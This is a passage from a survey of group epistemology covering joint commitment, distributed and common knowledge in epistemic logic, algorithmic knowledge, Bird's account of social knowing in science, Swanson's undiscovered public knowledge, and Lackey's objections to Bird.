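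De Ridder's account is the best of the replies, but it removes many of the examples that made Gilbert's account attractive. Philosophers often cite a search committee that settles on Alice as the best candidate, although every member ranks her second. If the members chose her only to keep the peace, the committee does not believe that she is the best. If they trusted their procedure, they now have a strong reason to believe its result themselves. De Ridder admits that a group will therefore rarely believe something that none of its members does. It can happen if a member thinks that a generally good procedure went wrong this time, or cannot bring herself to believe the result. He maintains that his account still differs from the summative view, since the members believe the answer because the group does, not the other way round.

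A member who thinks the procedure misfired makes a weak case for group knowledge, because her doubt may be justified. The vote of the 199 is a better case. All the voters might trust the procedure, and none of them would know the result between the last vote and the announcement. De Ridder mentions a similar example of Kay Mathiesen's and is not sure that the group has a belief at that stage. He says that if this were the only way for a group's belief to differ from its members' beliefs, it would be of little independent interest.

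### Results that nobody has noticed

In the basic case of joint commitment, every party openly expresses readiness to be bound, and everybody knows that the others have done so. Cockayne (2020) argues that this model works badly for very large groups. It may fit a congregation reciting a creed, but the members of the worldwide Church cannot have the common knowledge it requires. Raimo Tuomela eased the requirement by letting operative members decide for the group while the others tacitly go along. On his account, a company's directors can settle what it believes without consulting the staff, but they still have to know what they are settling.

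Gilbert and Pilchman describe a kind of case in which members may not know what their group believes. They can jointly commit themselves to believe whatever their leader says on some topic. If the leader then says that eating meat is wrong, they are all committed to believing this as a body, even those who have not heard about it. The leader, however, does know about it.

One could also try removing the leader. If the Chicago police had jointly committed themselves to believe whatever their central computer printed, they would be committed to its conclusion about Jimmy as soon as the page came out, even while the clerk was still carrying it unread to the mayor. But a joint commitment to believe something binds the members to speak and act as a believer would, and no officer can do that on purpose before someone has read the page. The department would have an obligation that nobody could yet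 carry out, which is very different from ordinary belief.

Simion and colleagues give examples in which nobody has even made such an agreement. They say a ship's crew can know how fast the ship is travelling, although each sailor attends only to his own task and none has considered the question. Similarly, a government may know that its budget will run out before the end of the year, although its members have never met to agree on this and none explicitly believes it. They conclude that a group can know things it has not accepted. A defender of joint commitment can plausibly deny that the crew or the government knows these things, since nobody could act on the information until somebody had worked it out. But a defender who thinks the crew does know needs a different account of how it knows.

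## Distributed knowledge and the logic of pooled information, from the 1980s

A ship's crew may have enough information between them to settle a question that none of them has considered. In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out exactly what a group of people or machines can settle by pooling their information. They needed this for computer networks, where each processor has to act on its own memory and messages although the task may depend on the state of the whole network. Halpern and Moses (1990) called this pooled knowledge distributed knowledge in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, an expanded version of a 1984 conference paper.

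### Possible worlds

Their account uses a model of knowledge close to one the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962. A possible world is a way things might be, described in as much detail as the question requires. An agent is a person or machine that has information, and information rules out worlds. Someone who looks out of her window and sees rain can rule out every world in which it is dry outside her house, but not those in which it is dry in the next town.

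Logicians write w ~ᵢ v when agent i cannot tell world w from world v with the information she has. They write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows that φ", where φ stands for any claim. The definition is:

- Kᵢφ is true in world w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that w ~ᵢ v.

A woman at her window knows that it is raining outside her house, but not whether it is raining in the next town.

In Halpern and Moses's version, a processor cannot tell two situations apart if its view, such as the messages it has sent and received, is the same in both. It follows that an agent knows only truths, because she can never rule out the actual world. When she knows something, she also knows that she knows it, and when she does not know something, she knows that she does not. This last property is too strong for people, since someone who mistakes a false belief for knowledge does not know that she lacks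 knowledge.

The definition does not require belief or justification. In this sense, an agent knows whatever follows from her information, even if she has never thought about it.

### What the members can rule out together

A group taken together can rule out a world if any one member can. Halpern and Moses therefore define distributed knowledge by the worlds that no member can rule out. If Dφ means "φ is distributed knowledge in the group", then:

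- Dφ is true in world w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that w ~ᵢ v for every member i.

In mathematical terms, the group's relation is the intersection of its members' relations.

Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, illustrate this with a closed box that contains a penny and a quarter. Someone tells Alice which side of the penny is up, tells Bob which side of the quarter is up, and tells Charles only whether the two coins match. Let p be the claim that the penny shows heads and q the claim that the quarter does. There are four possible worlds, and if both coins in fact show heads, the three agents can rule out the following:

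| Penny, quarter | Alice | Bob | Charles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Heads, tails | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Tails, heads | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Tails, tails | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

Suppose Alice knows p but not q, Bob knows q but not p, and a third person knows that p and q are either both true or both false, but not which. Neither Alice nor Bob knows "p and q", but they have distributed knowledge of it because it is true in the only possible world consistent with their combined knowledge. Either of them could also work it out with the third person.

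Baltag and Smets use such models to compare groups. One group knows at least as much as another if every world open to the first is also open to the second. Alice and Bob together know at least as much as Charles, although he knows that the coins match and neither of them does. Alice alone and Charles are incomparable, because each can rule out a world that the other cannot.

A group can also have distributed knowledge from the absence of a message. In an example from *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), Alice and Betty each have a daughter, who is at either the playground or the library. Each girl has promised to call her mother if she is at the playground without the other girl. Neither mother gets a call. For all Alice knows, Betty's daughter is alone at the playground and has called Betty, and Betty is equally unsure about Alice's daughter. Together, the mothers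 can rule out that either girl is alone at the playground, so they have distributed knowledge that the girls are in the same place.

### From distributed to common knowledge

Distributed knowledge is the weakest kind of group knowledge that Halpern and Moses define. It is weaker than some member knowing the claim, which is weaker than every member knowing it. The strongest kind is common knowledge, which Gilbert requires for a joint commitment. Many network programs are meant to turn a weaker kind of group knowledge into a stronger one. In a deadlock, for example, several processors each wait for another and none can proceed. The network has distributed knowledge of the deadlock before any single processor knows about it, and a detection program passes messages until one does.

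A well-known puzzle shows why it can matter that everyone knows that everyone knows something. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But the girl thinks that she may be clean, in which case the boy would see no mud, so she does not know that he knows this. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. The girl can then work out that the boy must have seen mud on her, since otherwise he would have said yes, and he can reason in the same way about her. When the father asks again, both say yes. Both already knew what he had announced, but his announcement made it common knowledge.

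Common knowledge can be very hard to reach. Two generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If the first general proposes to attack at dawn, he needs to know that the message arrived. The second general sends an acknowledgement, but then he needs to know that it arrived, and no number of further messages is enough. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can fail in this way, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway.

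This is awkward for Gilbert's account, since people make agreements by post and e-mail. Halpern and Moses describe weaker conditions that groups can often meet, such as everyone eventually knowing, and a defender of joint commitment could probably use one of these instead.

### Whether distributed knowledge is a group's knowledge

The Chicago police department did not have distributed knowledge of where Jimmy was, although the concept seems to fit cases of scattered facts like this one. The three facts that its officers separately knew about the missing boy made it only very likely that he was the child with the man. None of the officers could rule out a world in which another seven-year-old had the same T-shirt. The department would have had distributed knowledge of where Jimmy was if some officer had also known that there was only one such T-shirt in the city.

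Even then, it would be odd to say that the department knew. The definition applies to any set of agents, including all the people whose surnames begin with K, and hardly anyone would say that this group knows whatever follows from its members' combined information. Halpern and Moses explain distributed knowledge as what a person would know if they knew everything that each member knows. A defender of the summative view can accept this, because it leaves open whether the group itself knows what that person would know.

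### What members can tell one another

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* describes distributed knowledge as the knowledge that would emerge if the members were allowed to communicate. This description fits the coins and the two mothers, but not every case.

One reason is that members may be unable to put what they know into words. Suppose the suspects in a theft include identical twins, and everything two witnesses can say about one twin is equally true of the other. One witness can rule out the first twin, and the other can rule out the second. By the definition above, they have distributed knowledge that neither twin is the thief. But each can say only that one of the twins is innocent, which is not enough to clear both. If the twins were in the room, the witnesses could clear both by pointing to them.

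*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) discusses an abstract case of this kind and suggests that agents might also merge their databases. It contrasts the definition by intersection with a stricter one, under which a claim is distributed knowledge only if it follows from the sentences that the members know. It distinguishes twelve definitions, which differ in how much each member may share, whether members take turns, and whether everyone or only one member must learn the result. Some of these are equivalent. For instance, if each member may share only one sentence, it makes no difference whether they take turns.

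Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, constructed a model in which two agents know exactly the same sentences and neither knows q, but q is distributed knowledge by the intersection definition. Roelofsen (2005), in *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, gives a simpler example with four worlds in a ring. The claim p is true in the first and third worlds and false in the second and fourth. Alice cannot tell the first world from the second, or the third from the fourth. Bob cannot tell the second from the third, or the fourth from the first. If the first world is the actual one, the only other world Alice considers possible is the second, and the only other one Bob considers possible is the fourth. Together they have ruled out both worlds where p is false. But the same sentences are true in the second and fourth worlds, including sentences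 about what Alice and Bob know, so neither can tell the other which of the two they still consider possible.

Van der Hoek and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen in a model with finitely many worlds if, for any two of them, some sentence is true in one and false in the other. The coin example is such a model. Roelofsen thinks both definitions are useful, and that the choice depends on whether agents can tell worlds apart only by what they can say. The stricter definition is usually better for a committee or research team, which has to reach its conclusions in speech or writing.

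Members can also make a claim false by sharing what they know. Suppose Bob knows that the quarter shows heads and suspects that Alice has peeked at it, but Alice knows she has not. They then have distributed knowledge that "the quarter shows heads, and Alice does not know it", because Bob knows the first half and Alice knows the second. Once they tell each other, Alice learns that the quarter shows heads, and the claim becomes false. Bob could come to know the claim if Alice told him she had not looked and he said nothing, but Alice could never know it.

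Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, use the sentence "p, and agent 1 does not know p" to show that distributed knowledge differs from what members would know after talking. The members can learn that the sentence was true before they talked, but it is no longer true once agent 1 has learned p. Ågotnes and Wáng therefore introduce a separate notion, resolved knowledge, and write Rφ for "φ is true after the members have shared all their information". To check Rφ, one gives every member the combined information of the whole group and then checks whether φ is true in the new model.

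They prove that a group can make φ common knowledge by sharing everything if and only if its members already had distributed knowledge that φ would be true afterwards. Talking does not change how a coin landed or where a child is, so members who have distributed knowledge of such a fact can always make it common knowledge, provided they really can pass on everything they have. (Experiments since 1985 have tested how far real groups do so.)

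*Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) restates another result from this work, that any sentence about resolved knowledge can be translated into an equivalent sentence about distributed knowledge alone. So what the members would know after sharing everything depends only on the facts and on what each member can rule out beforehand. In this respect the logic agrees with the view that a group's knowledge supervenes on its members' minds.

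### When pooling evidence destroys knowledge

In all these models, adding a member never reduces a group's distributed knowledge, because the new member can only rule out more worlds. This assumes that nobody has misleading evidence. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) drop this assumption in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models*. In their models, an agent knows a claim if she has true evidence that establishes it and is consistent with every other piece of evidence she has.

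Their example is a murder trial. A woman called Daisy is dead, and her husband is guilty of a crime if he killed her or if he intended to. In fact he did both. The jury's foreperson has heard two pieces of testimony:

- A colleague truthfully said that the husband had asked about collecting life insurance after a sudden death, which is evidence of intent.
- A friend lied that he and the husband were watching television together at the time of the murder.

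The detective has two other pieces of evidence, neither of which the court admitted:

- A drunk witness correctly identified the husband as the killer.
- The husband forged a series of old love letters to show that he had no wish to harm her.

The foreperson concludes that he is guilty because he intended to kill Daisy, which is consistent with his being at home when she died. The detective concludes that he is guilty because he killed her, which is consistent with his not having planned it. Each reaches a true conclusion from true evidence that none of their own other evidence contradicts, so each knows that he is guilty. But if they shared their evidence, the alibi would contradict the identification, the letters would contradict the testimony about the insurance, and the alibi and the letters together would suggest that he was innocent. Neither would then know that he was guilty. On this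 definition, the pair does not know that he is guilty, even though both members do.

Other logicians have treated this as a fault in the definition and proposed alternatives under which a larger group never knows less. Baltag and colleagues reply that people who can be wrong cannot tell which of their beliefs amount to knowledge, so they cannot share only those. They can share all their evidence, and new evidence sometimes defeats what a person knew before. Baltag and colleagues prove that group knowledge, as they define it, is exactly what each member would know if everyone shared all their evidence.

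A defender of the summative view can reply that the two know the husband was guilty as things stand, but would stop knowing it if they talked. This is better than replying that the foreperson never knew, on the grounds that a talk with the detective would have changed her mind. Misleading evidence exists about most things, so that standard would leave people with very little knowledge. The example still shows that a group can lose knowledge by pooling its evidence, even if everyone is honest and reasons well.

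### Copies with the same information

If φ is true in every world that an agent cannot rule out, and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is also true in all those worlds. So in the possible-worlds model an agent knows every consequence of what she knows. She also knows every truth of logic and mathematics, because these are true in all possible worlds. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of an attacker on a computer system who cannot factor a large number, whereas an agent in the model who knew the number would also know its factors.

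The problem affects a standard illustration of distributed knowledge. Van der Hoek and colleagues imagine three computer scientists working on a proof that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. One has proved a first lemma, another a second, and the third that the two lemmas together imply P ≠ NP. If they met at a conference, they could put the proof together. But if P ≠ NP is true, it is true in every possible world, so each of the three already knows it in the model's sense. The example works only if we treat the theorem as a fact that could have been false, like a coin having landed heads. For the same reason, every ideal agent knows the million digits that the Pi Society memorised.

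If every member of a group is a copy of one ideal agent, with the same information in every possible world, then all the copies fail to distinguish the same worlds. Their indistinguishability relations are therefore identical, and the intersection of identical relations is that same relation. So Dφ is true if and only if Kᵢφ is true for a single copy i, and a billion copies have no more distributed knowledge than one. Halpern and Moses note that when processors base their knowledge on one shared memory, all the levels from distributed to common knowledge coincide, and the same is true of these copies.

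The copies gain nothing by dividing up the work if they use only the information they started with. But a copy that gets information from outside, for example by reading a document the others have not seen, may be able to rule out worlds that they cannot, and the group is then like Alice and Bob with the two coins.

People, unlike ideal agents, gain by dividing up work. Suppose someone wants to know whether a 20-digit number is prime, and the only method she knows is dividing it by every smaller number up to its square root, which may be nearly ten billion. At one division a second, without a break, this could take her about 317 years. A thousand copies of her, each taking a thousandth of the range, could finish in about 116 days. If the number is prime, each copy then knows that it has no divisor in her part of the range, but no copy knows that it is prime until someone has collected all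 thousand reports. The possible-worlds model cannot describe this, because in the model she knew from the start that the number was prime. HCH, the imagined tree of time-limited copies, is a group of this kind whenever its copies have only the question and what they already remember.

### Algorithmic knowledge

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* describes the possible-worlds approach as suitable only for "ideal knowers". In 1994 Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge for agents with limited ability to compute. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a claim and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and she knows the claim if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes". Halpern and Pucella call the algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only when the claim is true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only when the claim is false in at least one of them. Because the algorithm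 may return "?" for any claim, the agent need not know everything that follows from her information. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* separates implicit knowledge, which an ideal agent would have, from explicit knowledge, which agents can actually compute and use.

One can also avoid omniscience by listing the sentences an agent knows, by requiring that she be aware of a claim before she can know it, or by letting her consider contradictory worlds possible. Halpern and Pucella report that, in their basic form, these three approaches and algorithmic knowledge can all represent an agent who knows any finite list of sentences and nothing else, so she could know "p and q" without knowing p. They therefore place very few constraints on what knowledge is like. An advantage of algorithmic knowledge is that one can add conditions on the algorithm, such as soundness or a limit on its running time.

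We can extend the idea to groups by asking what the members' joint procedure returns. Suppose the number is prime and each of the thousand copies has four months. One copy alone would have to return "?", because she can test only about a thousandth of the range. A procedure that assigns each copy part of the range and collects the reports returns "Yes". In this sense, a thousand people with identical information can know something that one of them alone cannot, only because they can do more computation together.

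Such knowledge need not be fixed by members' minds alone, since the procedure may depend on records or equipment, as the Pi Society's depended on its list of names. But an algorithm that would return "Yes" if someone ran it is different from one that already has. A person who can do long division can work out whether 8,633 is prime, but until she does, she doesn't know that it is 89 times 97 in the way she knows her own name. Likewise, the thousand copies don't know their conclusion in that way before anyone has combined their reports. Once one of them does, she has a trusted conclusion, because she has checked a thousandth of the range herself and has the other copies' word for the rest.

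## Bird's social knowing, 2010 to 2022

In 2010 the philosopher Alexander Bird argued that the scientific community can go on knowing a published result that no living scientist has heard of. He calls this social knowing. He holds that "scientific knowledge", in one common sense, names a state of the scientific community, not the total of what individual scientists know. A historian who describes the growth of scientific knowledge under Queen Victoria, for example, is describing how that community changed.

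### Dr Q. and Dr N.

Bird's argument relies on two imaginary scientists. One, Dr Q., is a recluse who makes a discovery, hides her results and dies. She knew something that the scientific community did not.

Bird imagines a Dr N., who works in a field that attracts little interest and publishes a discovery in the *Journal of X-ology* after peer review. A few years later Dr N. has died, and the editor, the referees and the paper's few readers have died or forgotten it. Later still, a Professor O. needs results from the field and finds the paper by searching the indexes. She cites it in her own widely read work, and many other scientists then read it. *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* (Carter 2015) quotes Bird's verdict that the deaths and the forgetting are irrelevant. On his view, the community knew the result all along because it was "in the public domain, available, through the normal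 channels" to anyone who needed it.

The Dr Q. case is meant to show that a community can fail to know something that one of its members knows, and the Dr N. case that a community can know something that none of its members knows. The Dr Q. case does little to undermine the summative view, which has never implied that a community knows whatever any one of its members knows. The Dr N. case is the serious challenge, because nobody in it seems to have knowledge that could count as the community's.

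The two cases also count against supervenience on members' minds. Suppose Dr Q. and Dr N. had discovered the same thing, and Dr N.'s paper is in the library while Dr Q.'s is in a drawer. No living person has heard of the result in either case. If the community knows it in one case and not in the other, the difference must lie outside its members' minds. A defender of supervenience might appeal to past minds, since Dr N.'s paper once had referees and readers, and Carter observes that the discovery came from Dr N.'s own intellectual effort. But suppose a few of Dr Q.'s friends read her manuscript and then forgot it. The history of people's minds is then much the same in both cases, and Bird would still say that only Dr N.'s result is scientific knowledge.

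It would be odd to say that scientific knowledge shrank when Dr N.'s last reader forgot the paper and grew again when Professor O. opened the journal. People also know many things they are not thinking about, as a sleeping woman knows her own telephone number. But someone who once wrote a number in a diary, and has since forgotten both the number and the diary, can at most find out the number. Jennifer Lackey thinks the community is like this second person and does not yet know Dr N.'s result. Bird's best answer is that scientists routinely search the indexes, so searching does for the community what remembering does for a person. This is plausible for a field whose members do search before they start work, and much less so for one whose members seldom look at old papers.

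### The conditions for social knowing

Bird does not count every group with a library as a knower. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, quotes three conditions that a group has to meet:

- **Propositional outputs.** The group characteristically produces statements that something is the case.
- **Truth-filtering.** It has mechanisms whose function is to ensure that these statements are true, or to make this more likely.
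- **Use.** The statements feed into social action or into further inquiry, including the group's own.

The particular result must also be true and accessible to the members who need it, though not necessarily to the general public. Bird did not offer a full definition. Povich points out that Lackey combined these requirements into one, and he accepts her version.

Bird models the conditions on how a person knows things. Her senses and reasoning produce beliefs that tend to be true, and she uses those beliefs to act and to work out more. The conditions do not mention belief, however, so Bird only has to show that published results play the same role in a community that beliefs play in a person, not that the community has a mind.

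An account of group knowledge must also say which collections of people count as groups. Bird (2014), in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, takes his answer partly from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who distinguished societies held together by their members' likeness from those held together by the division of labour. In the second kind, people depend on one another as the organs of a body do. Scientists depend on one another in this way too. A chemist who cannot build her own spectrometer, or check the statistics in every paper she cites, relies on people who can.

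This allows the scientific community to be a single knower even though its members have never agreed to anything as a body, which Gilbert's account would require. Hiller and Randall note that most philosophers of group knowledge have juries, committees and small research teams in mind, whereas Bird is mainly concerned with much looser groups. His requirement also rules out arbitrary collections, such as people whose surnames begin with K, because their members do not depend on one another's work.

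### Semiconductor physics and philosophy

Bird's main example is the community of physicists who study semiconductors, the materials from which computer chips are made. Pharr (2025), in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, applies each of the conditions to this field. The physicists specialise, and they need one another's skills to do and check their research. They typically publish articles in journals such as *Physical Review B*. They also develop techniques and apparatus, but usually have to describe these in words to share them. Referees check whether the methods were appropriate and whether the results fit earlier findings, and engineers then test many of the results by building things that depend on them. The results are used in chips, in particle accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider, and in further papers.

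So the field seems to pass, but Bird's wording of the truth-filtering condition is weak. Suppose that 30 in every 100 papers submitted to a journal are right, and that peer review raises this to 50 in every 100 published. Peer review makes truth more likely, but a reader who trusted a published paper at random would be right only half the time, and it would be wrong to say that the community knew the 50 true results. Pharr's stricter version of the condition requires mechanisms reliable enough to give knowledge.

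Under the stricter wording, Dr N. is a worse example than semiconductor physics. Engineers have built things that would fail if the physicists were wrong, but the only check on Dr N.'s paper was peer review. Peer review misses many errors, and even thousands of readers failed to notice those in the Harvard study of public debt. Perhaps the community had only published a true claim, and came to know it when Professor O. and others used it. Bird could avoid this objection by changing the story so that several laboratories repeat Dr N.'s work before everyone forgets it.

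Pharr doubts that specialist communities in philosophy, such as metaphysicians and epistemologists, are integrated enough to know things socially. Most papers in the semiconductor journals have between two and twenty authors, who combine their separate work into one result. Most philosophy papers have a single author, who draws on other people's work to produce her own. Philosophers also share fewer standard methods for checking one another's results, and produce fewer joint conclusions that outsiders can use. The number of authors is poor evidence, since mathematicians long wrote most of their papers alone while relying on one another's theorems. The lack of shared checking methods is better evidence, because without them a community cannot easily filter out its mistakes.

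It is also unclear how accessible a result must be to count as social knowledge. A paper that any specialist could find in ten minutes clearly counts, and one shelved in the wrong building probably does not, but most old papers fall somewhere in between. Hiller and Randall, who defend a view close to Bird's, argue that accessibility is not necessary, and that accessibility, truth and the three conditions together are not sufficient. On their account, a group's knowledge depends on whether its system for handling information works properly for the group's purposes. This would explain why a misplaced paper matters less to a community that has no use for it, but it requires an account of the purposes of something as large as science.

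### Nobody knows, or nobody has any idea

Carter distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The moderate claim, the non-summative view, is that a group can know something that no member knows. The radical claim is that a group can know something that no member is aware of, meaning that every member is completely oblivious to it. The radical claim is stronger because a person who is oblivious to something does not know it, but a person can think about something for years without knowing it.

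One of Carter's examples supports only the moderate claim. A committee of three experts checks a seller's statement that a pot was made in Japan around 300 AD. They pool their evidence, follow strict scientific standards and reach the joint position that the pot dates from about 14,000 BC. All three are creationists who privately believe that the Earth is less than 6,000 years old, so none of them believes the committee's finding, and none knows it.

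If joint acceptance is enough for group belief, the committee knows how old the pot is. But its members have all the evidence and understand what it shows. Like the creationist schoolteacher Stella, they lack only belief. The example therefore gives no reason to think a group can know something when nobody in it has the grounds. Carter also mentions a warship's crew who bring the ship safely into port although no sailor knows its position. If no sailor has even considered its position, this example would also fit the radical claim.

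The community still knows Dr N.'s result only if the radical claim is true, because nobody alive has heard of it, let alone accepted it. Someone who holds only the moderate claim can say that the community knew the result while a few readers still accepted it, and stopped knowing it when the last of them died or forgot it. The same choice between the two claims arises for the Chicago police computer's print-out before the mayor reads it. Dr N.'s result is the easier case for Bird, because at least one person once understood it and had good grounds for it.

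### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Dr N. had at least published his conclusion. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson drew attention to conclusions that nobody had stated, although the evidence for them was already in print. He called them undiscovered public knowledge.

His first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm in the cold. According to the paper *EpiphaNet*, a few reports had found that Raynaud's patients had thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than normal. Other articles, which did not mention Raynaud's, had found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that the patients' platelets, the cells that form clots, tended to clump together, and that a substance in fish oil reduces this clumping. According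 to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson called such literatures "complementary but disjoint" because they bear on one another but share no articles.

Swanson wrote that nobody had previously suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, and he published the medical argument in 1986. In 1988 researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may help them tolerate cold and may delay the spasms.

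*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* describes undiscovered public knowledge as "implicit in the literature and yet is not known by anyone". The findings published before 1986 did not establish that fish oil helps, although one can read this description as saying that the medical community already knew it when no doctor did. A substance can thin the blood without relieving a disease in which the blood is too thick, so the Albany doctors ran a trial. Pooling all the evidence would have given them a good hypothesis, but not knowledge that the treatment works.

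The evidence supported the more modest conclusion that fish oil was worth testing on Raynaud patients. The community did not know even this on Bird's conditions, because no journal or textbook had stated it. The community had produced the premises, but nobody had drawn the inference, just as no officer in Chicago had put together the three facts about Jimmy. The community would still not have known the conclusion even if the premises had strictly implied it, since one person can also know the premises of an argument without noticing what follows from them.

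The conclusion was also much harder to reach than Dr N.'s, which Professor O. could find by looking up her subject and reading. *EpiphaNet* describes a search that began with Raynaud's syndrome, moved on to blood and ended with fish oil. But *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a test of automated methods, says that Swanson's search was not open-ended like this. When its program started from Raynaud's and ranked other topics by how many connections they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. On a more refined measure, it came 1,512th.

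Even if the program had run before 1986, its list would not have given the community knowledge. The list has more than a thousand topics and includes the right answer without identifying it, so it fails as a filter for truth. A better program, which produced a few suggestions that were nearly always correct, would be a harder case. If doctors routinely relied on it, its output would meet Bird's conditions as soon as it appeared, even before anyone had read it.

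The same literature on hidden connections raises a difficulty for the Dr N case. Undiscovered public knowledge includes published refutations and needed qualifications that nobody has connected with the claims they undermine. If an unread paper can give the community knowledge because anyone could look it up, then an unread paper with contrary evidence should presumably count against that knowledge in the same way. The community would then often not know things that its members reasonably believe, having never seen the contrary paper.

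### Bird's 2022 book

In *Knowing science*, Bird (2022) makes social knowing part of a general theory on which science aims at knowledge and progresses when it adds to the community's stock of it. Ross (2023), reviewing the book in *Alexander Bird's Knowing Science*, reports that Bird still holds that scientific knowledge neither reduces to nor supervenes on what individuals know. *Functioning but Aimless Science*, a critical essay, lists this view among the claims that might succeed or fail independently of the rest of the book.

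The book has a better example than Dr Q. of why individual knowledge is not sufficient for social knowledge. Jhun (2025) explains in another review, *Knowing Science*, that Bird uses the tale of the emperor's new clothes, in which everybody knows that the emperor is naked but there is no social knowledge of it. This defeats the simplest summative view, on which a group knows whatever most of its members know, but not the version that Kallestrup considers, on which the operative members must also know that the others know.

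The larger change concerns evidence, which Bird argues is whatever can serve as a sound basis for inferring further knowledge. In modern science, he says, it seldom consists of reports of what anyone saw or heard. Jhun mentions Bird's example of meteorology, where machines collect and process much of the data. If evidence need not pass through anyone's senses, there is less reason to insist that a person must be aware of the conclusion. Povich notes that Bird had already suggested in 2010 that knowledge without awareness would become more common as research became more divided and automated, and had mentioned the Large Hadron Collider as a possible example.

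This argument depends on social knowing, however, because Bird also holds that all evidence must be knowledge. Readings that no person has looked at can therefore be evidence only if somebody or something already knows them, and the obvious candidate is the community. Someone who denies that a community knows its unread papers will also deny that it knows its unread measurements. Birch (2023), in *Knowing Science, by Alexander Bird*, criticises Bird's reasons for thinking that science might need no human element, and argues against the idea that a group can know what none of its members knows.

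Ross is tempted to go further than Bird, and wonders whether individual scientists have scientific knowledge at all, or only use, cultivate and protect the knowledge that science has. This goes too far, because on the day before Dr N. sent off his paper, he had better grounds for his result than anyone else has ever had, and it would be strange if he came to know it only when a journal accepted it.

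Bird's book also sets a high standard for knowledge. Scientists often infer that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. Bird thinks this can make it rational to prefer the hypothesis, but that the inference yields knowledge only when the evidence leaves no other explanation. Ross worries that some whole disciplines would then produce hardly any knowledge. By this standard, the community knows the result in Dr N.'s forgotten paper only if his evidence excluded every alternative, and few single papers do that. A trial with 32 patients would also not have been enough for a doctor or the community to know that fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome, since chance could still have explained the result.

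## Lackey's objections to Bird and the replies, 2014 to 2025

Jennifer Lackey published the best-known criticism of Bird's account in 2014 and developed it in her book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2020). She argues that the scientific community cannot know Dr N.'s forgotten result, because nobody could sensibly act on it. She also argues that Bird cannot explain how a group loses knowledge when its members come to believe the opposite. On her view the community is only in a position to know the result, just as someone with an unopened letter on her desk is only in a position to know what it says.

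### Acting on a result that nobody remembers

Lackey relies on two principles. According to the knowledge-action principle, whoever knows something may rationally act as if it is true. For example, someone who knows that a shop is shut may reasonably stay at home. According to the group-member principle, a group does something only if at least one member does something that contributes to it. A company cannot sign a contract unless somebody signs on its behalf.

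Povich explains how Lackey derives a conflict with Bird's verdict. The argument concerns the years when nobody alive has heard of Dr N.'s result, d.

1. Suppose that the scientific community knows d.
2. By the knowledge-action principle, the community may rationally act as if d is true, for instance by asserting d or approving a drug that depends on it.
3. By the group-member principle, the community can do this only through its members.
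4. No member is aware of d, so a member who asserted it or approved the drug would be right only by luck.
5. It is therefore not rational for the community to act as if d is true, which contradicts step 2. So the community does not know d.

Step 5 follows from step 4 only with the further assumption that a group cannot act rationally on a claim unless some member who contributes to the act has reason to believe it. Neither principle includes this assumption, and Bird would reject it. Simion (2022), in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups', Jennifer Lackey*, also gives a reason to reject it, which is that each member may contribute only part of a group's act. Simion's example is the warship whose crew bring it safely into port although no sailor knows its course. On the real USS *Palau*, however, one man plotted the position and his superior could learn it from him, so the example helps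 Simion only if we imagine that nobody reads the result.

Povich replies that the knowledge-action principle is true only if it means that whoever knows something may rationally act on that knowledge. Suppose two officials both know that a drug is safe. One approves it for that reason. The other approves, without looking, every application that reaches her on a Friday. The second official acts in accordance with what she knows but does not act on it, so her approval is careless even though she knows that the drug is safe. A community that approves a drug while unaware of Dr N.'s paper is like the second official, whose carelessness does not show that she lacks the knowledge.

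This is a good answer to Lackey's derivation, but Povich still has to explain how a community could act on a result that nobody in it has heard of. He argues that the paper itself has to play a part in the decision. He imagines a reliable program that searches old papers for signs of quality, such as statistical significance and power. It passes the best ones to a second program, which the community also trusts and which recommends new drugs. The programs pick up Dr N.'s paper and recommend a drug, and a member of the community clicks "approve". The community has then acted because of the paper, even though the member who contributed to the act had never heard of d.

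The example shows that Lackey's two principles do not by themselves rule out group knowledge of which no member is aware. It does less to show that such knowledge exists. The person who clicks "approve" has good reason to trust the program, and that makes her click rational whether or not the community knows d. Dr N.'s own community also has no such program, so the paper can affect a decision there only if somebody reads it, and that reader will then know d herself. To say that the community was already acting on its own knowledge, Bird would again have to compare searching the literature with remembering.

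One could instead deny the knowledge-action principle, and Povich cites articles that do, including an earlier one by Lackey. For example, a man who knows he turned off the gas may still be right to check it before a month's holiday. But this would not help Bird much, because the man may act on his knowledge when less is at stake, whereas Lackey objects that nobody could rationally act on d at all.

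### The United Nations commission

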